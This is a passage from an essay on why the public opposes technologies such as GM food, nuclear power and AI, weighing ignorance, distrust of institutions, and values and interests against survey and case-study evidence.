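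Groups of ten rats are far too small to show whether the maize causes tumours. If half of all rats of this breed develop tumours within two years whatever they eat, a group of ten will usually have anywhere from two to eight rats with tumours by chance alone. With nine treated groups for every untreated one, some treated groups will look worse by luck. The journal's editor found no sign of fraud but retracted the paper because the results were inconclusive. The team republished it in another journal in 2014. Other European scientists later fed the same maize to much larger groups of rats for two years and found no harm.

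Séralini's team let journalists read the study early only if they agreed not to show it to other scientists, so the first reports contained almost no criticism. Séralini published a book that month, and a documentary about the work reached French cinemas. Kenya's government cited the study when it banned imports of GM food in November 2012, and the ban lasted ten years.

Seed companies profit from public confidence in GM food, but others had found that they could profit from doubts about it. In *The Science-Information Climate* (2015), a chapter of the National Research Council workshop summary that also reported Hallman's surveys, the marketing consultant Stephen Palacios noted that some campaign websites let visitors donate directly to the cause. He added that food companies respond to what customers think, regardless of the scientific evidence, and gave the example of the restaurant chain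 Chipotle's plan to drop GM ingredients.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, websites circulated a coloured map of tsunami wave heights in the Pacific as a picture of radiation spreading towards America. In China, a rumour spread that iodised table salt would protect people from radiation, and shoppers emptied the shelves. But Chinese salt contained roughly 20 to 50 milligrams of iodine per kilogram, and a protective dose for an adult is about 100 milligrams, so an adult would have had to eat at least two kilograms of salt, which would be fatal.

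These claims were false and some did harm, but they explain only a small part of the opposition to either technology. Europeans were rejecting GM food more than a decade before Séralini's paper, and people who followed the meltdown of three reactors on television had reason to worry about nuclear power without seeing a fake map.

### What mistaken fear can cost

Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors within months of the Fukushima accident. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power stations to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost power. In a 2019 working paper, they put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, most of it from roughly 1,100 extra deaths a year caused by air pollution. In the version published in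 2022, they lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. They concluded that a government would have to greatly overestimate the risk of reactor accidents to think the closures worthwhile.

This is strong evidence that closing working reactors can kill people, and the deaths get little attention because nobody can identify the victims. It is weaker evidence that ignorance led to the closures. Angela Merkel, the chancellor who ordered them, had trained as a physicist. Germany had also passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, partly because of the waste, and Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only in 2010. Voters' fear surely hurried the decision, but Germany could have made a deadly mistake for reasons other than ignorance of physics.

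### Which knowledge matters

Ahteensuu defends the deficit model more carefully than most companies do. Ahteensuu sees nothing inherently wrong with explaining opposition by ignorance, and thinks ignorance accounts for at least part of many cases, but does not claim it accounts for all of them. Showing that some well-informed people object therefore does not refute this position.

Ahteensuu then argues that besides asking who knows best, we have to ask "what knowledge is relevant and to what extent?" Someone who knows little about genetics can still understand what they are objecting to. A molecular biologist knows far more than a shopper about whether a new protein in maize could make someone ill, but that expertise helps much less in judging whether patents will raise the price of seed. A farmer may know more than either about how pollen blows between two particular fields.

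The most useful fact for a shopper who wonders whether GM food is safe may be that nearly all the relevant scientists think it is. Pew Research Center found that only 14% of Americans believed that almost all scientists considered GM food safe, while 53% believed that half or fewer did. Not knowing about this consensus is a better candidate for the deficit model than not knowing school biology, although the most extreme opponents of GM food also tend to score worst on science quizzes.

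But the same survey found that half of the people who cared a great deal about GM food thought most scientists considered it safe, compared with 37% of those who cared to some extent and 43% of those who cared little. Yet three-quarters of the people who cared a great deal thought GM food was worse for their health. Many of the most worried people therefore seem to have known roughly what scientists believed and disagreed with them.

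### Facts, forecasts and values

The gap between specialists' and the public's views doesn't show why they disagree. Specialists differ from the public in income, sex and employer as well as in knowledge. Among the AI specialists in the 2024 survey, 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years, according to Pew Research Center. All of them worked on AI, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the 27-point difference. Sex explains only part of the gap between specialists and the public. If the specialist sample had contained equal numbers of men and women, about half would have been positive, still far above the public's 17%.

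The weight specialists' views deserve depends on the kind of question. Whether GM food now on sale is safe to eat is mostly a question of established fact. Researchers have run experiments and compared disease rates, and the results agree. When 88% of scientists but only 37% of the public say the food is safe, the public is mostly wrong, and the industry is entitled to say so.

Any claim about how AI will affect jobs over the next twenty years is a forecast, and knowing how to train a neural network gives little insight into whether employers will hire more people or fewer. The specialists were sometimes more pessimistic than the public. Among specialists, 62% expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Anyone deferring to experts on jobs also has to choose among them, since the chief executive of Anthropic forecasts mass unemployment and most conference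 authors do not.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public for predictions about the American economy. The typical member of every group expected annual growth of 2.5%, and predictions varied more within groups than between them. If expertise led people to the right answer, one would expect the experts' predictions to be close together and some distance from everyone else's.

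The public sometimes forecasts better than the specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reported that the typical AI expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. According to Stanford HAI, the public thought this more likely than the experts did. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, Live Science reported. On most other questions about AI's abilities, however, the public had expected slower progress than the experts did.

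Some disagreements are about values. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the 2026 study for general readers, reports that 57% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists. Economists know more about what such a scheme would cost, but economics cannot settle how much a society should pay so that nobody goes without work.

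Whether to build more nuclear plants depends on facts, such as whether a particular reactor design has melted down, and forecasts, such as how much a new plant will cost. It also depends on value judgements, such as how to weigh a small chance of losing a town against cleaner air. Scientists who favour more plants may be right about all of these, but the 20-point gap in support between scientists and the public doesn't show which of these they disagree about.

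### What specialists stand to gain

In the 2024 survey, 76% of the AI specialists expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Both groups could be right about themselves, since a researcher whose skills are in demand and a call-centre clerk can understand the technology equally well and expect opposite things from it. Trust also varied with where specialists worked: 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. The people in business may know something reassuring that academics don't, or people who distrust AI companies may avoid working for them.

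Self-interest can be hard to tell from expertise. In Pew Research Center's *Elaborating on the Views of AAAS Scientists, Issue by Issue*, 79% of physicists and 75% of engineers wanted more nuclear plants, compared with 65% of all the scientists. Physicists and engineers know more about reactors, and some of them would get work building them. Engineers were also much more supportive of offshore drilling and fracking than other scientists, which suggests they tend to like large energy projects. On animal research, a direct stake made only a modest difference. Among biomedical scientists, 96% of those who had recently experimented on animals favoured such research, compared with 86% of those who had not. Physicists were less likely than the public to call the space station a good investment, although it is one of the most expensive scientific projects ever built.

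Opinion on GM food hardly varied between scientific fields, with 91% of biomedical scientists and 88% of chemists calling it safe to eat. Most chemists don't profit from GM crops, so self-interest is a poor explanation for their answer.

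## The case that opposition reflects distrust of institutions

People sometimes reject what experts tell them because of how those experts, or their employers, have behaved before. Brian Wynne reached this explanation by studying hill farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, who grazed sheep on the fells near Sellafield, the nuclear site formerly called Windscale. The farmers were not campaigning against anything. In the first week of May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto their land.

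### The three-week ban

Scientists and ministers at first called the effects of the fallout negligible. But on 13 May the agriculture ministry found Cumbrian lamb with 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, 50% above the limit for food. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and Wales, and said the ban would last three weeks. Restrictions across the UK affected about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026). Nisbet later worked on alternatives to the restrictions.

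The ban was meant to last three weeks because a lamb excretes about half its caesium every twelve days. A lamb at 1,500 becquerels would fall below the limit of 1,000 in about a week and reach roughly 450 after three. This assumed that the lamb would take in no more caesium, which the scientists expected because clay in the lowland soils they had studied holds on to caesium and keeps it out of new grass. But the fells have acid, peaty soil, where roots take the caesium up again, so the lambs kept eating it. On 24 July the ministry extended the ban indefinitely, and the last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012, 26 years after the accident.

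Officials made serious mistakes in what they told the farmers, but their reassurances to people who ate lamb were more accurate. Inspectors measured more than 11,000 carcasses in 1989 and found none over the limit. The Food Standards Agency reassessed the risk in 2010 and 2011 and estimated that even the most exposed consumers would receive about a fifth of the yearly radiation dose that international guidance uses as a benchmark.

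In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne describes how scientists advised farmers to keep their lambs until caesium levels fell. Hill farms have very little valley grass, and farmers normally sell their lambs in late summer and autumn before it runs out. One farmer said keeping them would reduce the pasture to "a desert in days", which would also harm the next year's breeding. Farmers who followed the advice and missed the deadline for selling lost their compensation. One official suggested feeding the sheep straw, and a farmer replied that no sheep would even look at it.

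The scientists also tested bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, by spreading it on fenced plots and measuring the sheep that grazed there. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fell would lose condition behind a fence. The sheep did lose weight, and the scientists quietly abandoned the trial. In their published paper, they suggested that the bentonite might have caused the loss. The farmers had predicted the weight loss, though, which is a reason to prefer their explanation.

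### Chernobyl or Sellafield

The land that stayed under restriction formed a crescent close to Sellafield, and many farmers suspected that the site had contaminated it. Scientists had good evidence against this. Nuclear fuel leaves both caesium-137, which takes about thirty years to halve, and caesium-134, which takes about two, so older contamination contains proportionately more caesium-137. Fresh Chernobyl fallout had about twice as much caesium-137 as caesium-134, whereas material from Sellafield typically had about ten times as much. At public meetings, government scientists said that this "fingerprint" cleared Sellafield.

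They later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale. The farmers were right that some of the contamination was older and some was local, though they were wrong if they thought Chernobyl had little to do with it.

Wynne's team carried out more than fifty interviews with farmers and their wives, officials, scientists and others. Asked why they did not believe the fingerprint evidence, many farmers talked about the secrecy that had followed the fire. The team came to see that this answered the question, though at first they had thought it did not. The farmers could not check a gamma-ray measurement, so they asked whether the people who could check it had told them the truth before. They also noticed that the same scientists had recently been just as sure about the three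 weeks.

Distrust was an imperfect guide to what officials had known, however. Some farmers thought officials had known all along how long the caesium would last and had hidden it, while others thought the officials were ignorant and too arrogant to admit it. Wynne points out that these theories contradict each other, but treats both as ways farmers defended their identity as specialists. That may explain the theories' appeal, but it doesn't make both true. Each could be partly true, though, because some ecologists told Wynne that they had warned the government and it had ignored them.

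Lack of knowledge and distrust can also occur together. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a critical review in Times Higher Education of a book modelled on Wynne's study, noted that the local people interviewed for the book had great difficulty with science and also suspected experts. The Cumbrian farmers did not know how caesium behaves in peat, but neither did the scientists who advised them, so lessons in radiation physics would not have protected the farmers from that advice.

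As the distrust explanation predicts, the farmers believed some sources and not others. Nisbet reports that they came to trust scientists from the nearby Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, who lived in the area and were open about what they didn't know. They also helped the teams who measured their sheep and discussed the readings with them. But they never came to trust central government. This is imperfect evidence for the distrust explanation, because the local scientists understood upland farming and may have given better advice.

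The farmers Wynne studied were not opponents of nuclear technology. Many had relatives or neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and they kept their doubts out of media interviews. The study shows why people doubt official advice, but that doubt is only part of what the industries are trying to explain when they talk about opposition.

### Focus groups on GM food

The European Commission funded a larger study, known as PABE, of agricultural biotechnology, a technology that people were opposing. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) reports on 55 focus groups held between September 1998 and October 1999, eleven each in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK. Each group had six to eleven people who did not know one another, and some groups met twice, for a total of 70 sessions and 140 hours of discussion.

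Outside Germany, recruiters told people only that they would discuss changes in food, so that nobody would read up on GM crops beforehand. Each group in the main round talked about food and farming for half an hour before the moderator brought up GM organisms. The moderator then gave a short definition and some examples, and finished with typical arguments from a regulator, a company and an environmental group.

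The researchers also carried out at least twenty interviews in each country with people active in the dispute, including staff of seed companies and supermarkets, civil servants, scientists and campaigners. They attended these insiders' meetings and read their documents. They wanted to compare what the insiders believed about the public with what members of the public said.

They listed ten common beliefs about the public and called them myths. Among these were the beliefs that people are either for or against GM organisms, that they demand zero risk, and that sensational media manipulate them. Campaign groups also held some of these beliefs, including the belief that people mainly worry about their own health.

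### The tomato question

The first myth was that ignorance of scientific facts is the main cause of the problem. Insiders often supported it with a question from the Eurobarometer, the Commission's regular opinion survey, which asked whether this statement was true or false: "Ordinary tomatoes do not contain genes, while genetically modified tomatoes do." The statement is false, because all tomatoes contain genes. In 1999, 35% of Europeans answered correctly, 35% answered wrongly and 30% said they did not know.

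Yet the researchers often heard insiders say that 70% of Europeans thought ordinary tomatoes had no genes. That was twice the true share of 35%. The researchers don't say where the 70% came from, but it is close to the 65% who either answered wrongly or didn't know, so insiders may have counted people who said they didn't know as holding the false belief. Even 35% probably overstates how many people firmly held it, since some people must have guessed when answering a true-or-false question.

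Participants in the focus groups knew little genetics, but they usually said so. One asked how GM organisms differ from a garden graft. Participants commonly assumed, wrongly, that tasteless supermarket tomatoes were already genetically modified, and some mistakenly thought they had been eating GM food for many years. A group of people with scientific training in other fields knew no more about the technique than the rest.

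Marris and colleagues argue that if everyone in Europe learned overnight that all tomatoes contain genes, the dispute would probably continue, because the focus group participants' main questions would still be unanswered. This is plausible, but the focus groups didn't test it, since nobody taught the participants genetics and then asked them again.

### What participants asked

Participants wanted to know why anyone needed GM food, who would benefit from it and who had decided to develop it. They asked why nobody had told them before it reached the shops. They wondered whether regulators had enough power to stand up to large companies, and who would be responsible if the crops caused unforeseen harm. Some of their questions were about safety, such as whether anyone had studied long-term effects and how. A company could answer those with evidence, but explaining the biology would not answer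 the question of who is liable.

The researchers found that participants drew on three kinds of lay knowledge, meaning knowledge from experience rather than scientific training. One kind was about plants and animals. Participants pointed out that bees fly from field to field and that pests tend to overcome whatever farmers use against them. They asked how long maize engineered to kill insects would keep working, even in countries where the press had not yet raised the question. The later spread of glyphosate-resistant weeds showed that this was a sensible question to ask about GM crops in general.

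Another kind was about human error. Participants expected people to break rules or apply them carelessly, and thought crops engineered to produce medicines would one day end up in food. StarLink maize was found in taco shells the year after the last group met.

The third kind, which participants used most, was about how institutions had behaved in the past. They often mentioned BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle. Nisbet records that 178 people died after eating infected beef and that farmers slaughtered more than four million cattle to contain the outbreak. Insiders thought BSE had destroyed the public's trust in regulators. Participants instead described it as a typical example of how officials behave, along with pollution and earlier food scares. In their account, officials say something is safe, admit no uncertainty, and act only after a scandal forces them to. Participants expected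 the same with GM crops.

Some insiders complained that the public had confused BSE with GM food, since the infectious agent in BSE contains no DNA. But the participants were making a point about officials, not biology. If regulators were wrong about beef, people have a reason to give less weight to their word on maize, though this doesn't show whether a particular food is harmful. Evidence that does not depend on the regulators' word has since shown that approved GM foods are safe to eat.

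Participants were more favourable to genetic modification in medicine. Insiders attributed this to the personal benefit to patients. Participants mentioned benefits, but they also talked about how medicines reach people. They described a doctor who explains the drug, a leaflet that discloses possible side effects, and somebody who monitors patients afterwards and can withdraw the drug. The researchers acknowledge that this picture was idealised. Few participants knew that medicines made with GM organisms, such as insulin, were already in use. Still, they seemed to judge the same technique differently according to the institutions around it.

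They did not ask for zero risk either, although insiders often said they did. They assumed that nobody can foresee every effect of a new technology, and they distrusted officials who spoke as though somebody could. They admired the aim of feeding the world but saw companies' claims that GM crops would do so as a marketing ploy.

### How much the focus groups can show

The 55 groups contained between 330 and 600 people, whom the researchers chose for variety. Such a sample can show which arguments people use, but not how many Europeans would use them or whether distrust is more common than unfamiliarity.

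The reasons people give in a discussion also don't always explain how they came to hold a view. Someone who finds GM food distasteful might mention BSE because it sounds like a better reason. Participants generally grew more hostile to GM crops as a session went on. The researchers attribute this to the lack of good answers to their questions, but two hours of hearing other people's doubts could have had the same effect.

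The researchers also held a view before the study began. Wynne had been making the argument about institutions for years, and their 1997 proposal already suggested that people feel more at risk when they have no influence over decisions. They were surprised to find nearly the same arguments in every country, and considered whether the teams' shared framework explained this. They decided that it did not, but accepted that only other researchers could answer the question more fully. They were open about this, but agreement between their five teams is still weaker evidence than agreement between five independent studies would be.

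The recruiters also left out people already involved in the dispute, and most participants saw both good and bad in GM crops. The study is therefore better at explaining why ordinary people hesitated than why some became committed opponents.

### Losing trust and regaining it

The psychologist Paul Slovic offered a general reason why institutions struggle to recover from episodes like BSE. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), he argued that conflicts over risk are a side effect of a participatory democracy in which social and technological changes keep destroying trust, rather than a result of public ignorance or irrationality. He thought trust takes a long time to build and can disappear in a moment.

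Slovic gave several reasons why trust is easier to destroy than to build. Events that destroy trust, such as an accident or a lie, are specific and easy to notice, whereas good management usually produces no noticeable events. People give bad news more weight than good news and find its sources more believable. Distrust also reinforces itself, because people who distrust a company avoid dealing with it and interpret its later actions negatively.

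Slovic's evidence came from a survey that he later archived as *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998). He asked people how much each of 45 imagined news events about the management of a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust. In 1993 he analysed the answers of 103 college students, who said that bad events would affect their trust much more strongly than good ones. The only event that would have raised their trust substantially was the plant setting up an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut it down.

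This evidence is modest because students only imagined how they would react, and Slovic chose the events. If the bad events on a list are more dramatic than the good ones, they will get bigger ratings even if people treat good and bad news the same way. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) describes two later surveys in which people's reactions depended on both the kind of news and how much they already trusted the nuclear or food industry. A trusted company may therefore survive a bad story that would ruin a less trusted one.

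It can be rational for trust to fall faster than it recovers. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 90% chance that the local plant's managers are honest. Honest managers get through a year without a scandal 99% of the time, and dishonest ones 80% of the time. A year without a scandal should raise the resident's estimate to about 92%, while a scandal should cut it to about 31%. It would then take about fourteen years without a scandal to bring the estimate back to 90%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever dishonest managers usually avoid being caught.

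The same example shows how trust can fall unfairly, because scandals sometimes happen to honest managers. Slovic's account therefore applies to institutions that deserve distrust and to some that don't. He also thought that news media and interest groups publicise bad news more than good, which gives some support to the industries' complaint about the press, though BSE really was mishandled.

### Trust in AI companies

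AI companies have lost trust, or never gained it, over a much shorter history. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported in August that surveys in Europe and America found the public more wary of AI than impressed by it, and less trusting of AI's makers than of the technology. This fits Amodei's description of a "crisis of trust", although survey answers about people and about products are hard to compare.

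Pew's 2024 surveys are a better test of whether ignorance explains the distrust. In them, 59% of the American public and 55% of AI specialists had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The two groups had similar levels of distrust even though they disagreed sharply about AI's effect on how people do their jobs. If people distrusted AI companies mainly because they knew little about AI, the specialists should have trusted the companies much more.

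The polls can't show that distrust of the companies makes people oppose AI. People who dislike AI for some other reason may come to distrust the executives who promote it.

### Trust as a communication problem

By 2001, officials often accepted that the public distrusted them, and they usually proposed to restore trust by communicating better. Marris and colleagues thought this repeated the original mistake, because officials still blamed public misunderstanding, now of regulators instead of genes, and expected better messages to correct it.

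The researchers argued that trust depends much more on how an institution behaves than on how it communicates. They suggested that institutions admit past errors, say openly what they don't know, explain how they weigh competing interests, and punish fraud and mismanagement severely. Institutions would have to do this for a long time and on many subjects, because people judge GM regulation partly by how officials handled beef. Slovic's students gave a similar answer when they valued a board that could close the plant.

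This advice is right for an institution that has behaved badly. It is less clearly right for one that has behaved well but has a bad reputation, because outsiders can't easily tell the two apart. The well-behaved institution does have a communication problem, and measurements that residents can watch or repeat might help. Cumbrian farmers accepted surveys in which inspectors tested every sheep on a farm within a day of its leaving the fell, when caesium levels were highest, and were then confident that their flocks were clear.

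### Why the deficit model survives

Marris and colleagues asked why insiders still believed things about the public that earlier research had contradicted. They noticed that officials and companies learned about the public mainly from opinion polls, the press and campaigners. Polls with fixed answers tend to sort people into supporters and opponents. Insiders quoted the raw results, press releases and short articles in *Science* and *Nature*, but not the books in which the same survey researchers analysed the results more fully. The campaigners whom insiders met had reasons to take more extreme positions than most people do.

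The researchers also suggested that a deeper cause was many insiders' view of science as neutral and separate from society. If the public's objections come from ignorance, science can remain the only proper basis for decisions about GM crops. *In science communication, why does the idea of the public deficit always return?* (2016) similarly concludes that the strongest reason the deficit model survives is the habit of treating scientific knowledge as superior to every other kind.

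In *The lure of rationality*, Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016) argue that the deficit model persists partly because scientists' training leads them to believe that the public processes information rationally. They also blame institutions, including graduate programmes that seldom teach scientists to communicate with the public. They add that scientists' perception that the public lacks knowledge is linked to how they see the people who make up that public. Finally, they argue that the model survives because it can easily influence policy.

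These explanations are plausible, but a belief can persist for bad reasons and still be partly true. Ten years after co-writing the 2016 essay, Yeo joined Besley in warning against rejecting the deficit model entirely.

PABE's own conclusion also resembles the model it criticises. The researchers wrote that insiders' misunderstanding of the public was a major cause of the deadlock over GM food. But they did not expect information alone to correct it, because insiders had heard much the same thing from earlier studies without changing their minds. They therefore called for institutions to change their habits of thought and practice.

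## The case that opposition expresses values and interests

If opposition mostly expresses people's values and interests, neither better teaching nor more honest officials would end it. Those values include views about which kinds of risk are worth running, regardless of the expected number of deaths.

### Chosen risks and dreaded ones

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineer who later became the first head of the Electric Power Research Institute, published an article in *Science* about how much risk society accepts in return for a benefit. He inferred this from accident statistics rather than by asking people, assuming that society had found by trial and error a tolerable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities. For each activity he estimated the deaths per hour of exposure and the yearly benefit per person in dollars. For similar benefits, people seemed to accept about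 1,000 times more risk in activities they chose, such as skiing, than in those imposed on them, such as the electricity supply.

Otway and Cohen (1975) rechecked Starr's calculations in *Revealed Preferences* and found that the results, including the figure of 1,000, depended heavily on how one handled the data. Starr stressed that deaths were only one of the social costs. Accident statistics also show the risks people put up with, which may not be the risks they find acceptable, since a household can't easily choose a different power grid.

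Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and other psychologists in Oregon asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a local club and risk specialists to rate thirty activities and technologies on nine characteristics, including whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether they dread it. All four groups gave similar ratings, and nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale.

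The students and League members ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the thirty activities, while the specialists ranked it twentieth. Yet the students and League members also gave it the lowest estimate of American deaths in an average year. Many of them, however, expected an enormous toll in a disastrous year, an expectation that the engineers behind the *Reactor Safety Study* would have called a factual mistake.

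Slovic drew this research together in *Perception of risk* (1987). People's ratings of a hazard's different characteristics tend to rise and fall together, so he could reduce them to two dimensions. A hazard scores high on "dread" if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in how it distributes risks and benefits. It scores high on "unknown" if they see it as new, invisible, poorly understood by science and slow to show its harm. Reactor accidents and radioactive waste scored high on both. Handguns were dreaded but familiar, microwave ovens were unfamiliar but not dreaded, and bicycles scored low on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Specialists' judgements of risk followed expected deaths instead.

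Robert DuPont had treated much the same features as causes of nuclear phobia. Slovic saw some wisdom as well as error in public reactions to them. Suppose one technology kills ten people every year and another has a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000. The expected number of deaths is the same, but a person might reasonably prefer the first, because a region can cope with ten deaths a year and might never recover from 10,000 at once. The deficit model is more plausible for the "unknown" dimension. If people rate a technology as risky because they believe scientists don't understand it, and scientists do, better information ought to help.

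These studies explain why people worry more about reactors than about bicycles. They are much worse at explaining why one neighbour worries about a reactor and another doesn't, because the strongest correlations come from averaging everyone's answers for each hazard and then comparing the hazards.

### Values and scientific literacy

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has tried to explain why neighbours disagree about risk. According to his theory, cultural cognition, people tend to adopt the beliefs about risk that fit the values of their groups. He contrasts hierarchical individualists, who respect established authority and want the government to leave markets alone, with egalitarian communitarians, who distrust inequality and want society to look after its members. Accepting that industry is dangerous would justify restricting it, which the first group dislikes and the second welcomes.

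In a 2012 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Kahan, Slovic and others tested whether people are unconcerned about climate change because they are ignorant. They gave about 1,500 American adults a science quiz and some numerical problems, and asked how serious a risk climate change posed. If ignorance were the reason, the best scorers should have worried most, but overall, concern fell slightly as scores rose. Concern rose a little with scores among egalitarian communitarians and fell among hierarchical individualists, so the gap between the two groups was widest among the highest scorers.

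The pattern was different for nuclear power. Concern fell in both groups as scores rose, but it fell further among hierarchical individualists, so the gap widened here too. This gives the deficit model some support, since better-informed people were less concerned whatever their values, but greater knowledge did not bring the two groups' views closer together.

Kahan's explanation is that one person's opinion about the climate has almost no effect on the climate, but disagreeing with friends and colleagues can harm that person, so people use their abilities to defend what their group believes. This single survey can't establish that, because it measured everyone once and taught them nothing.

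Later research has narrowed the claim. In 2017 Caitlin Drummond and Fischhoff examined a long-running American survey and found that people with more education and scientific literacy were more polarised about climate change, evolution and stem cell research, but they found little political or religious polarisation over GM food. A 2021 replication of one of Kahan's experiments, with its plan registered in advance, did not confirm that more numerate people interpret data in a more partisan way. The pattern seems to appear where a subject is already tied to political identity, which GM food mostly isn't.

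### Banning GM food whatever the benefits

Values can affect views on GM food without following party lines. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, asked whether many opponents see genetic modification as simply wrong, much as most people see selling human organs. In the summer of 2013 they recruited 1,022 Americans through an online panel that matched the population on age, gender and income. They excluded people who failed attention checks or contradicted themselves, which left 803.

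Of these, 515 people (64%) opposed genetically engineering plants and animals. The researchers counted an opponent as "absolute" if they also agreed that "This should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". That described 366 people, or 71% of the opponents and 46% of the sample. Absolute opponents reported more disgust when they imagined somebody eating a GM tomato, averaging 5.5 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.4 for other opponents and 2.6 for supporters.

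The researchers concluded that many opponents are "evidence insensitive". One weakness of their test is that people easily qualify as absolute opponents. When the researchers asked the same questions about fishing that kills dolphins, 72% of people qualified, though many of them had probably eaten tuna without making sure that no dolphin died.

Gray and Schein (2016) reanalysed the data in *No Absolutism Here* and found that perceived risk was by far the best predictor of support for legal restrictions on GM food. It predicted the views of absolute opponents slightly better than those of other opponents, which would be surprising if absolute opponents ignored consequences. Once Gray and Schein accounted for risk and anger, disgust no longer predicted support. They suggested a parallel with child prostitution, which nearly everyone would ban however great the benefits, because they think it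 harms children and can't picture a version that doesn't.

This is a good objection, but it doesn't settle whether the disgust or the belief that GM food is dangerous came first. As Scott and colleagues pointed out, someone who finds GM food disgusting may rate it as dangerous for that reason. It also isn't certain that disgust is the right emotion. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) found in *What lies beneath?* that a tendency to feel creeped out by strange things predicted absolutist answers better than a tendency to feel sick at them.

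Royzman and colleagues then challenged the question itself. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* reports five studies of people who had agreed that GM food should be prohibited whatever its risks and benefits. Most had misunderstood the question or could not give a valid answer to it. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who still could not answer it, absolutism fell to nearly zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world where GM food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it in that world.

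Many opponents of GM food still give absolutist answers in surveys. In Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, 81% of American opponents, 87% of German ones and 93% of French ones said that consequences did not matter. They were also less willing than other opponents to eat GM food and more willing to campaign against it, so the answer does identify people who feel strongly. But Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, asked German supporters mirror-image questions, such as whether the government should allow GM crops however great the risks. Supporters agreed on average with 1.4 of three such statements, compared with 2.3 for opponents. Hardly any supporters can literally mean that a crop should be legal whatever harm it does, which suggests that opponents' absolutist answers may not be literal either.

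Yoel Inbar, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, has since moved towards the critics. In *Mitigating consequence insensitivity for genetically engineered crops*, Inbar and Waldhof (2022) surveyed 3,025 Germans and followed up absolutist answers with further questions. People often contradicted the unconditional ban they had just endorsed. Inbar and Waldhof conclude that such answers express a strong moral belief and that policymakers should not take them literally.

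This means values explain less of the opposition than the 2016 figures suggested, because most opponents would apparently accept GM food if they believed it was safe and worthwhile. A leaflet still might not persuade them that it is. Calling opponents "evidence insensitive" is also convenient for a seed company, which can then treat their principles as a reason not to answer them.

### Who gains and who pays

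People often accept a risk when they can see a benefit. Participants in the focus groups on GM food had asked who needed it and who would benefit, and the Eurobarometer survey compared views of the benefits and risks of different technologies. In *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005*, Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues (2006) analysed interviews with about 25,000 people in the 25 countries of the European Union. Interviewers asked whether each technology was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether it should be encouraged. The table covers gene therapy (treating disease by altering a patient's genes), pharmacogenetics (tailoring drugs to a patient's genes) and GM food. It includes only people who gave one of the three most common sets of answers, about half of those asked.

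| Technology | Support it and see no risk (%) | Support it despite the risk (%) | Oppose it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene therapy | 44 | 36 | 20 |
| Pharmacogenetics | 57 | 33 | 10 |
| GM food | 25 | 17 | 58 |

Europeans generally thought gene therapy was risky but wanted it anyway, while those who thought GM food was risky mostly saw no reason to accept the risk. This is hard to reconcile with a general fear of genetics, and GM food was also the technology most people had heard of. The first GM crops mainly made weeds and insects easier for farmers to control, and shoppers got food that looked and tasted the same. When a product doesn't benefit shoppers, even a slight doubt is reason enough to buy something else, and they can refuse it without misunderstanding the biology.

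Benefit to the buyer does not fully explain attitudes to GM food, though. When asked what might persuade them to buy it, Europeans were most receptive to better health, fewer pesticide residues and less harm to the environment. A lower price was unconvincing. In some countries, as many as 55% rejected every reason offered.

Offering money can increase opposition. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee interviewed people in a part of Switzerland under consideration for a nuclear waste store. Just over half said they would accept it. When the interviewers added that parliament would pay each resident thousands of dollars a year, acceptance fell to about a quarter. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee thought people would accept the store as a civic duty but not in exchange for money. If people opposed such sites purely out of self-interest, the payment should have raised acceptance.

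AI's gains and losses often fall on different people. IntelligentHQ's *The Violent AI Backlash* (2026) reports that 56% of Americans earning under $50,000 a year fear that AI will replace jobs their families depend on, though this figure doesn't show that richer families worry less. "Disruption has winners and losers," the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily told IntelligentHQ, adding that many Americans did not expect to be among the winners. That expectation could be wrong, but teaching people how neural networks work would not remove it.

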